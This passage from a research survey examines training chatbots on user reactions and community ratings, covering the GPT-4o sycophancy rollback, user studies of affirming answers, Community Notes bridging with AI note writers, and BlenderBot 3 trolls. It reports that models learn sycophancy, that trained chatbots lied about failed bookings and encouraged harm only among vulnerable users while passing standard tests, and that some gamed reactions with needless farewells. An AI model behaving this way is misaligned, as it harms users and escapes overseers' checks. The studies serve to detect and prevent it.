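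By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update added a further reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier chats and added more recent data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

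Other accounts put more of the blame on feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Neither of OpenAI's statements gives the weight assigned to user feedback or the results of retraining the model without the thumbs signal. That comparison would be needed to tell how much of the sycophancy came from the buttons.

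How OpenAI missed the problem is better documented. Its offline test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but OpenAI says none of the hands-on testers explicitly flagged sycophancy. Its pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' unease and later called this the wrong decision.

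Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, among several candidate versions of ChatGPT, users preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate people and to prolong conversations, and staff created a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the fault, because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, a flattering model scores well on the same measures that helped make it so. An independent test would have had to measure something else, such as whether the model changes a correct answer when a user objects.

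Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted by Fortune, offered another explanation, that people prefer flattering answers when they compare two replies but tire of flattery once it is everywhere. This would explain the complaints after the launch. It fits less well with the finding that HH's test users came back more often, unless the test was too short for them to tire of the flattery. The people who complained may also have differed from the typical user.

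In response, OpenAI promised to let problems with behaviour or personality block a launch even when A/B results are good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early.

Restoring the previous version didn't fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

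### How people rate an answer that takes their side

The GPT-4o update changed too many things at once to show how users respond to flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied that response separately in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

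One set of questions came from r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as lying about having sent documents.

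The paper's main result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and no rate is 49% higher than zero. The human rate was zero because of how the posts were chosen, but the result held against other baselines, including crowd workers' judgements.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such answers. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a conflict and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. One also varied how warm and human the answer sounded, and the other whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to affirm or criticise them. The table gives the estimated effect of an affirming answer on scales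 from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to apologise or make amends. A reward model trained on those ratings would favour answers that take the user's side. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Telling people that an AI had written the answer lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence on them. A neutral tone didn't reduce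 it either, which suggests that making a chatbot less effusive wouldn't fix the main problem.

Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, and someone who rates an answer half a point higher in a survey may not press a reaction button. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer agreement to disapproval, but not that they prefer agreement to a tactful answer that presents both sides.

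Ratings probably depend on whether the rater is the person being flattered. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion and produced two versions of each answer, one of which agreed excessively with the questioner. Human raters, who had no stake in the opinions, chose the flattering version about half the time. The flattery was often crude, such as praise for an insightful question, so it isn't directly comparable with the affirmation in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Still, the two results are consistent if flattery mainly influences the person being flattered.

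This would weaken the argument that users, having asked the question, are better judges than annotators. Users know what they wanted, but they also have something to gain from hearing that they were right. In Cheng and colleagues' Reddit data, the critical verdict came from the votes of strangers who weren't part of the conflict, which are another kind of community feedback.

Replacing users with LLM judges might make sycophancy worse. The three judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time. Reward models trained on a widely used preference dataset were closer to the human rate.

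### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot could learn to behave badly only with people who would reward it, which would be less visible than flattering everyone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models rated its replies, and the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to train it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

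They created four settings in which harmful behaviour could win approval:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence.
- In a booking service, the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
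- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- In political chats, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed them too.

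At first, every simulated user gave feedback that harmful replies could exploit, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy users so that most rewarded good advice and only a small group rewarded encouragement of their harmful wishes. Even when this group was 2% of users, the trained model encouraged their harmful wishes and gave the other users appropriate advice.

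This happens because a chatbot that treats everyone alike does best by giving good advice, which pleases 98 users in 100, while one that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100. The groups were easy to tell apart because the descriptions gave the vulnerable users traits that implied gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. But the targeting also appeared when the researchers didn't tell the model that these users were gullible.

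Averages can easily hide this kind of harm. If the helpfulness score fell by 3 points for 2% of users and stayed the same for everyone else, the overall average would fall by 0.06, close to the 0.07 drop in Meta's average at the smaller Love weight. Nothing suggests that Meta's chatbot targeted anyone, but the published averages are not enough to rule it out.

Standard tests also missed the behaviour. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When a trained model was prompted to reason before replying, its reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading it might not have exposed the problem.

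The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided in advance which users would reward harm. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting was unrealistic, and they had no real users. Real reactions are also much rarer than their simulated ratings. Their case depends on enough real people rewarding replies that harm them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Mental health professionals told the newspaper that the group prone to delusional thinking might be 5% to 15% of the population. The 2% in the experiment lies between these estimates, but the experiment didn't test a share near 0.07%.

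### Whether a small weight is enough

Han and colleagues respond to such worries that nobody has to train on reactions alone. They present hearts as one objective among several, with other rewards protecting helpfulness and safety, and consider a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. The helpfulness figures support them, since the chatbot's gain in hearts at that weight was about a third of its gain at 0.3, while its loss in helpfulness was a little over a quarter of the loss at 0.3. The team also saw no repeated goodbyes at 0.1.

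But other side effects did not shrink with the weight. At 0.1, the share of replies containing "bye" had already made about 60% of its eventual rise, follow-up questions had halved, and unsafe replies were as common as at 0.3. It seems the chatbot learned some easy ways to get heart reactions even at the smaller weight. A developer who judged that weight only by its helpfulness score would have missed these side effects.

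A weighted sum also lets a large gain on one objective offset a loss on another. Suppose a useful answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for love, and a needless farewell scores 0 for helpfulness and 3 for love. With a helpfulness weight of 0.7 and a Love weight of 0.3, the farewell wins by 0.9 to 0.7. With the Love weight lowered to 0.1 and the helpfulness weight unchanged, the farewell gets 0.3 and loses, but a farewell that scored 8 for love would get 0.8 and win.

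Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that rewards love only when the helpfulness score is already high. If a reply needed a helpfulness score of at least 0.5 to earn that reward, the farewell would lose no matter how many hearts it attracted. They expect this rule to allow goodbyes at the natural end of a conversation and prevent them elsewhere, but they didn't test it.

A constraint only blocks bad answers that its judge can detect. Flattery may easily pass a helpfulness threshold, since an answer that takes the user's side in a quarrel can be fluent, relevant and detailed. Williams and colleagues tried something similar, using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from making them, which is harder to detect.

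They also tried a version of the mixed objective by adding conversations from two standard safety datasets. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, the chatbot remained nearly as harmful in the therapy setting. It scored better on the public tests, so the added data mainly made the problem less visible. This is probably because general safety examples don't cover the specific situations where the chatbot is rewarded for misbehaving. Meta's safety reward had its own adversarial prompts, which leaves a similar gap.

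In the GPT-4o update, several changes together weakened the influence of ChatGPT's main reward, which had been restraining sycophancy. A weight that is safe in one training run may therefore be unsafe in the next, and developers have to test the combination each time. Meta's experiment changed only the Love weight, so its figures are much more informative.

### Reactions in release decisions

Companies use reactions to choose which version of a chatbot to release as well as to train it, so the weight in the reward limits only part of their influence. OpenAI compared several candidates in A/B tests and launched the one users liked best. Han and colleagues propose blocking any new version whose P[Love] score falls, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. Even if reactions had a small weight in each candidate's training, always releasing the best-liked one would still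 favour flattery over many rounds of updates. Limiting this effect requires a test that can reject a popular model, which OpenAI promised after April 2025.

Commercial pressure makes such a test harder to uphold. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the new version wasn't connecting with users and pointed them to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

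In a later memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and a place at the top of LM Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, read this as a move away from professional evaluators and towards engagement, even if that meant more sycophancy. But better use of user signals could also mean giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI had said it would.

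As of late 2026, outsiders can't easily tell which of these happened, because the companies have disclosed little about how they weight reactions in their current models. They can still measure how the models behave. Stanford researchers retested known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after someone first described them, as Gubailovsky reports in *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*. Sycophancy was one of three weaknesses that had grown worse. The finding doesn't show that reaction buttons caused the increase, since annotators' preferences and LLM judges can also reward agreement.

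## Community Notes and agreement between opposed raters

Upvotes, karma and heart reactions measure how much approval a text gets, so a large or enthusiastic group can outvote everyone else. Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, instead uses bridging, which requires a note to win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. It is the most developed attempt to keep popularity bias out of the signal rather than correct for it afterwards.

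Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If the scoring algorithm classifies a note as helpful, it appears under the post for everyone. The rest stay visible only to contributors, labeled "not helpful" or, far more often, "needs more ratings". Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems. X publishes its scoring code and the ratings, with raters identified by pseudonyms, so researchers can rerun the algorithm.

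### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. It predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The constant $\mu$ reflects how generous raters are in general, and $i_u$ reflects how generous this rater is. The viewpoint factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, $i_n$, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The algorithm infers the positions on the line from how similarly people rate the same notes, without any information about their politics.

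To fit the model, the algorithm looks for the values that minimise

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\left(\sum i_u^2 + \sum i_n^2\right) + 0.03\left(\sum f_u^2 + \sum f_n^2\right)$$

The model penalizes the rater and note terms five times as heavily as the viewpoint factors. It therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can, and the note term captures only the approval that viewpoints can't explain. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), which runs X's open-source code, gives the current thresholds. A note counts as helpful if its term is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower.

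X's full system adds separate models for some topics and groups, and filters out some raters and notes, but the note term still seems to largely determine which notes X shows. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the basic model on X's public data, and the resulting note terms almost perfectly separated the notes X had shown from those it had rejected, with an AUC of 0.993.

Suppose 700 raters are on one side, 300 are on the other, and all of them rate two notes either helpful or not helpful.

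| Note | Approval among the 700 | Approval among the 300 | Total approval | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 66% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

By total approval, A wins. Now suppose the model has placed the larger side at +1 and the smaller side at −1, and that all raters are equally generous, so $i_u$ is zero. With this many ratings the penalties hardly matter, and note A has to satisfy

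$$\mu + i_A + f_A = 0.9 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu + i_A - f_A = 0.1$$

This gives a viewpoint factor of 0.4 and leaves 0.5 for $\mu + i_A$. Note B has a viewpoint factor of zero, which leaves 0.6 for $\mu + i_B$. If $\mu$ is 0.2, A's note term is 0.3 and B's is 0.4, so X would show B but not A. If the larger side grew to 900 of the 1,000 raters, A's total approval would rise to 82%, but its note term wouldn't change.

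The example works because zero lies midway between the two sides. If the model placed the larger side at 0.6 and the smaller at −1.4, the same ratings would make $\mu + i_A$ equal 0.66, which is A's total approval, and A would score higher than B. The heavy penalty on note terms discourages this when both sides write about equally many partisan notes, because an off-centre zero would give one side's notes high terms and the other side's low ones. If most partisan notes came from one side, zero could lie off-centre.

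### Training a model on agreement

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them. They also proposed training the models on those ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Three of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X.

In RLCF, a reward model predicts how several types of rater would rate a draft. The system calculates a note term from these predictions and uses it as the reward. An ordinary reward model trained on pooled votes acts much like a Borda count, so the larger side has more influence because it casts more votes. Such a model would tend to score note A above note B, while RLCF would score B higher.

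Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong, which they call helpfulness hacking. It may also settle on a bland, inoffensive style. They suggest an extra reward for notes that try a new style or line of research. Their paper is a proposal, and they don't train a model in it.

### What X built

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025, through an interface that is open to the public. The team behind Community Notes runs the largest one, the Community Writer, under the same limits as outside developers. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how it worked in June 2026:

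1. A small neural network, the Notable Post Model, estimates whether a post is likely to get a note that X will show. It uses the post's text, its author's history and how people have engaged with it.
2. Two language models research the post on the web and on X, and each drafts up to three notes. One is Grok 4.20, a general model working from detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, has had extra training on Community Notes data.
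3. A classifier called ClaimOpinion picks each model's best draft. Its training data includes the verdicts on past notes and the reasons raters gave, such as "opinion or speculation".
4. Three further models can reject the draft. One is a version of Grok trained to predict whether a note will pass. Another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. The last checks images in the post against screenshots of the cited sources.
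5. After submission, a deletion model checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. It uses separate counts for raters with negative, neutral and positive viewpoint factors.

Community feedback serves as both training data and direct input while the system runs. CN Grok comes closest to RLCF, but Miller and colleagues say only that its training uses information about what people previously found helpful. It is unclear whether they simulated different types of rater, as Li and colleagues proposed.

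Very few posts make it through the whole process. In four weeks, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. The Notable Post Model kept 17% of them, the Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981, and X showed notes on 946.

The Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes in that period and 52% of those X showed, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that X ended up showing, compared with 17% for the top human writers. AI notes seem to add to human ones instead of just replacing them. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more notes a day than before AI writers began proposing notes.

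These figures show that the whole system works well by its own measure, but they don't show how much the training on ratings contributed. Choosing promising posts raises the share of notes that pass, and withdrawing failing notes early saves ratings, even if the writing is no better. Comparing CN Grok with Grok 4.20 would help. The Community Writer could submit notes from both models on a random 10% of posts, but Miller and colleagues don't report which model did better.

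### Two outside evaluations

Two outside evaluations seem to contradict each other. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, published by the US think tank R Street Institute in June 2026, found that X showed AI notes twice as often as human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer and found that X showed its notes less often than human ones.

| | R Street Institute | Li and Bakker |
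|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to March 2026 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| AI notes | 31,464, from 24 accounts | 1,614, from one writer |
| Human notes | About 392,000, on any post | 1,332, on the same posts as the AI notes |
| AI notes shown | 18.0% | 13.1% |
| Human notes shown | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Average ratings per AI note | 55 | 60 |
| Average ratings per human note | 81 | 110 |

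Most of the reversal comes from the human notes, whose success rate is twice as high in Li and Bakker's sample as in R Street's. The AI rate is only about five points lower. AI writers can work only on posts that users have flagged, and Li and Bakker's writer also skipped posts that seemed unlikely to mislead anyone or that it lacked the evidence to correct. Human notes on the remaining posts had a good chance of passing. R Street's sample covers human notes on any post volunteers chose to write about, and 18% of those notes were on posts the volunteers didn't consider misleading.

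Timing explains some of the rest. An AI writer has to wait until enough users have flagged a post, whereas a volunteer can write at once. On posts with both kinds of note in Li and Bakker's sample, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes get more attention, as early Reddit comments do, and the median human note received 51 ratings while the median AI note received 22. The algorithm's penalty pulls note terms towards zero, and its effect is stronger on notes with few ratings.

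Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had an average note term of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Under X's threshold, 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human ones would have passed, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. When the same person rated both kinds of note on a post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the rest.

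The AI writer had a small advantage that varied with raters' political views. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher.

The R Street Institute tried to correct for missing ratings by counting only notes that received a verdict. Among these, 89% of AI notes and 69% of human notes were rated helpful. But this measure still compares notes on different posts, and it leaves out notes that the algorithm held back because only one side supported them.

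In both evaluations, raters who disliked an AI note were more likely than raters who disliked a human note to say that the post didn't need a note, often because the AI writer had corrected a joke or an opinion.

Li and Bakker's AI writer combined two general models, Grok-4-fast and GPT-5-mini, with no training on Community Notes ratings, although ClaimOpinion screened its drafts. If a writer like this can already match or slightly beat volunteers, the success of AI notes in general is weak evidence that training on agreement, as in RLCF, works.

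### Too few raters

Most notes never receive a verdict. In R Street's data, 72% of AI notes and 80% of human notes still needed more ratings. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to pass, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. A verdict based on ten ratings is also imprecise. If 60% of people on each side would approve of a note, the share of ten raters who approve has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

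R Street estimates that X would have shown about 6,200 more AI notes if 7,040 neglected ones had received enough ratings, roughly doubling the AI total. This assumes the neglected notes were as good as the ones people rated, but some raters may have ignored notes that seemed pointless.

The shortage is worse in small languages. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek script received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and that X showed 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. If Greek notes had received as many ratings as other notes, X would have shown about 11.7% of them. The bridging rule itself doesn't seem to disadvantage Greek, but a model trained on its results would get few Greek examples, because only 1,921 of the 2.3 million notes were in Greek script.

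In February 2026, X also introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions written by early May. The notes generally improved as volunteers commented, and improved most when someone challenged the main claim. X still showed them less often than notes written by people or AI alone, and a major reason was that they received too few ratings.

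AI writers make the imbalance harder to fix, because developers can easily generate more notes but can't add volunteers to rate them. The Community Writer's filters save raters' time, but they also narrow what gets rated. On the largest feed, the Community Writer could cover 73% of the posts with successful human notes without the Notable Post Model, and 56% with it.

### Agreement and truth

Agreement between opponents is better evidence that a note is accurate than agreement between allies, because opponents are less likely to make the same mistake. Suppose each side wrongly approves of a false note 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both sides approve of it only 4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure is still 20%. Bridging therefore protects against partisan errors, but not against errors that both sides share, such as trust in an official statistic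 that turns out to be wrong.

The notes that pass seem to be accurate on at least one contested subject. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That study predates AI writers, so the notes came from people, not from models trained to write notes that pass.

X's incentives may make the two sides less independent. Since September 2022, contributors have gained or lost standing according to whether their ratings match a note's final verdict, and they need enough standing to write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after this change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and their agreement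 with a note's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

The pattern suggests that some raters began to vote for the result they expected, which resembles herding but doesn't require anyone to see the other votes. However, the study has no comparison group that kept the old rules. According to R Street's history of the program, X also began showing notes directly under posts in November 2022, soon after the change, which could have affected what people rated and how they rated it.

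Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, after accounting for their viewpoint, rather than to raters who agree with the verdict. Their method predicted new ratings better than X's algorithm. It would let consistent dissenters keep their influence, but also raters who are consistently wrong.

### True notes that one side rejects

A bridging rule can also block a correct note because one side rejects it. In the earlier example, if 95% of the larger side and 15% of the smaller side approved of a true note, its average approval across the two sides would be 55%, and it would lose to note B. R Street describes a filter in X's system that holds such notes back even when most of their ratings are positive.

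The success rates for different topics fit this concern. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X showed 27% of notes about scams and fraud but only 7% of those about immigration and 6% of those about Israel and Gaza. Notes on these political topics may contain more opinion and less fact, so the gap doesn't measure how many true notes X withholds. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) avoided this problem by simulating notes whose helpfulness was known. The algorithm failed to show many of the helpful notes under assumptions about bias that the researchers considered reasonable.

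Divisions other than political left and right may also matter. When Andreou and Sirivianos gave every rater and note a second viewpoint factor, the error in predicting new ratings fell by 6%, while a third factor barely reduced it further. They interpret the second factor as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

This second division is closely related to which notes X shows. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X showed 72% of those that also caused little division over institutions, but only 12% of those that caused the most. X's model has only one viewpoint factor, so it treats notes that divide raters over institutions as having weak appeal, even though people at one end of that scale find them helpful. X may be right not to show some of these notes. It could make its present rule stricter by requiring agreement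 across both divisions, or looser by requiring it across either one, but the ratings can't determine which is right.

A model trained on these verdicts may learn to avoid disputed subjects entirely. The Notable Post Model already steers the Community Writer towards posts where a note is likely to pass. Careful wording can offset some of this, since R Street found that X showed 15.8% of AI notes on political topics, compared with 5.7% of human ones. But wording won't persuade raters who reject the fact a note states.

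### Writing to please the raters

The same rater verdicts are used to train parts of the Community Writer, filter its drafts and measure its success. If raters regularly miss a certain kind of error, most of the system will miss it too. The check of images against source screenshots is a partial exception, because it uses the evidence as well as what raters have liked. Wen and colleagues showed that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing to people with little time to check them, and volunteers rating notes are in a similar position.

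There is no direct sign that AI note writers have started to do this. Li and Bakker's AI notes linked to sources rated somewhat higher for factual reporting than those in human notes (an average of 3.5 versus 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 5), and raters found the AI notes less argumentative. But a note can cite Reuters and still misrepresent its reporting, and an AI writer rewarded for approval from both sides would learn to sound neutral. To check, experts would need to compare a random sample of shown notes with their sources, without knowing the notes' ratings.

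Errors could spread widely because a few systems write so many of the notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes X showed in the first three weeks of May 2026. The Community Writer uses several accounts, so the eight may be less independent than they seem. Keith Coleman of X told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes shown proves that people value them. The growth is fair evidence of approval, but the Community Writer's training and filters also aim for approval.

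### Beyond note writing

Most community feedback lacks the information that bridging needs. To estimate viewpoints, the algorithm needs ratings from many people on the same texts and a record of who gave each rating. According to *Contributor Scores*, part of X's Community Notes documentation, a person needs at least ten ratings before their ratings can count in the second round of scoring. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset records each comment's total score but not who voted on it, so nobody can apply bridging using the dataset alone. Reddit could apply it if it has kept the individual votes.

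Chatbot reactions fit the method even less well. At Meta AI's usual rate of one heart per thousand messages, a typical user would need about 10,000 messages to leave ten hearts. Each heart would also belong to a reply that only one person had seen, so there would be no disagreement to learn from. A company could ask many users to rate the same replies, but this would be close to ordinary annotation. It could also train a model of different raters on Community Notes and use it to rate chatbot replies. Because that model would be trained on short fact-checks, it might rate medical advice or short stories poorly.

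*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also calls its approach reinforcement learning from community feedback, but it trains a model to predict which of two papers will attract more citations. Citations measure total attention, and the method doesn't check whether researchers from opposing schools agree, so its results can't show whether bridging works.

There is no good evidence yet that bridging improves models at anything except writing notes, and even there nobody has separated its effect from that of better post selection and filtering. A fair test would train two copies of the same model on the same ratings, rewarding one for predicted total approval and the other for the predicted note term. Judges who hadn't supplied the ratings could then compare the two models' accuracy on new notes and on unrelated questions. X is best placed to run this test because it prohibits developers from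 using its interface or content to train foundation models.

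## Hostile users, active minorities and shrinking forums

Community Notes tracks how each rater votes, but most training on community feedback treats every reaction as the sincere opinion of a typical user. Some users who give feedback are hostile, and many more users never give any. On some forums, the members who used to give feedback are leaving.

### Meta's public experiment with BlenderBot 3

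In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot, on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the company's report, describes the release as a way to study models that keep improving through conversations with the public, and says such models need learning algorithms that can withstand hostile users.

Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and could pick a reason for a thumbs down. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. 26% of the conversations met this definition, though the paper's introduction gives a figure of about 30%. A small trial before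 the launch had attracted much less hostility. After the press coverage, many people came to argue about politics or to talk about Meta and its chief executive.

Paid crowdworkers then judged samples of the chatbot's replies. The table shows how many they considered good, according to how the user had reacted.

| User's reaction | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
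| Thumbs up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Even in adversarial conversations, users tended to give a thumbs up to better replies and a thumbs down to much worse ones. People who insult a chatbot apparently rate it fairly honestly much of the time, so discarding all their feedback would waste useful information. But the ratings were noisy in both groups. Crowdworkers approved of about half the replies that users had marked as nonsensical.

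### Separating trolls from helpful users

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for ways to remove false feedback without losing the rest. They built a benchmark in which a classifier learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using about 200 examples, roughly ten from each simulated user. Half the users were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and the rest were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the standard version.

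The filters first train a model on part of the data and use it to predict the remaining labels. They treat a label as suspicious if it differs from the prediction, and a user as suspicious if many of their labels do. The table gives the final classifier's error rate with different filters. "Gaslight" trolls submit only subtly unsafe messages and label them all safe.

| What the filter removes | No trolls | Standard trolls | Gaslight trolls |
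|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious labels from everyone else | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Troll data, identified with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Looking at each user's labels together helps identify trolls because several odd labels are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose the model disagrees with 20% of a helper's labels and 70% of a troll's. One disagreement multiplies the odds that the user is a troll by 3.5, and eight disagreements in ten labels multiply them by more than 3,000.

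This method fails against gaslight trolls. Nobody else in the data labels such messages correctly, so the model has no correct examples to help it detect the trolls' false labels, and filtering makes the classifier worse than not filtering at all.

The method also treats disagreement as a sign of bad faith. That is reasonable for the benchmark, where every message has a known correct label. On questions of taste or values, the same filter could remove a sincere minority and make the remaining data look cleaner.

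Ju and colleagues also tried one of their user-based filters on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations, and it identified the bad ones more accurately than a method that judged each message alone. But they were testing whether it could detect trolling in what people wrote, not false ratings.

### What BlenderBot 3x gained

Xu and colleagues used the conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They first compared reward models trained on different labels:

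- 94,428 reactions from users gave an accuracy of 80.7%.
- The same reactions, after a filter had removed suspicious users, gave 82.0%.
- 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers gave 88.8%.
- The filtered reactions and the crowdworkers' labels together gave 89.2%.

The paid labels worked much better than the free ones, though there were only a quarter as many, and adding the free labels to them gained just 0.4 points. The comparison somewhat favours the paid labels, because the test consisted of messages on which three annotators had agreed.

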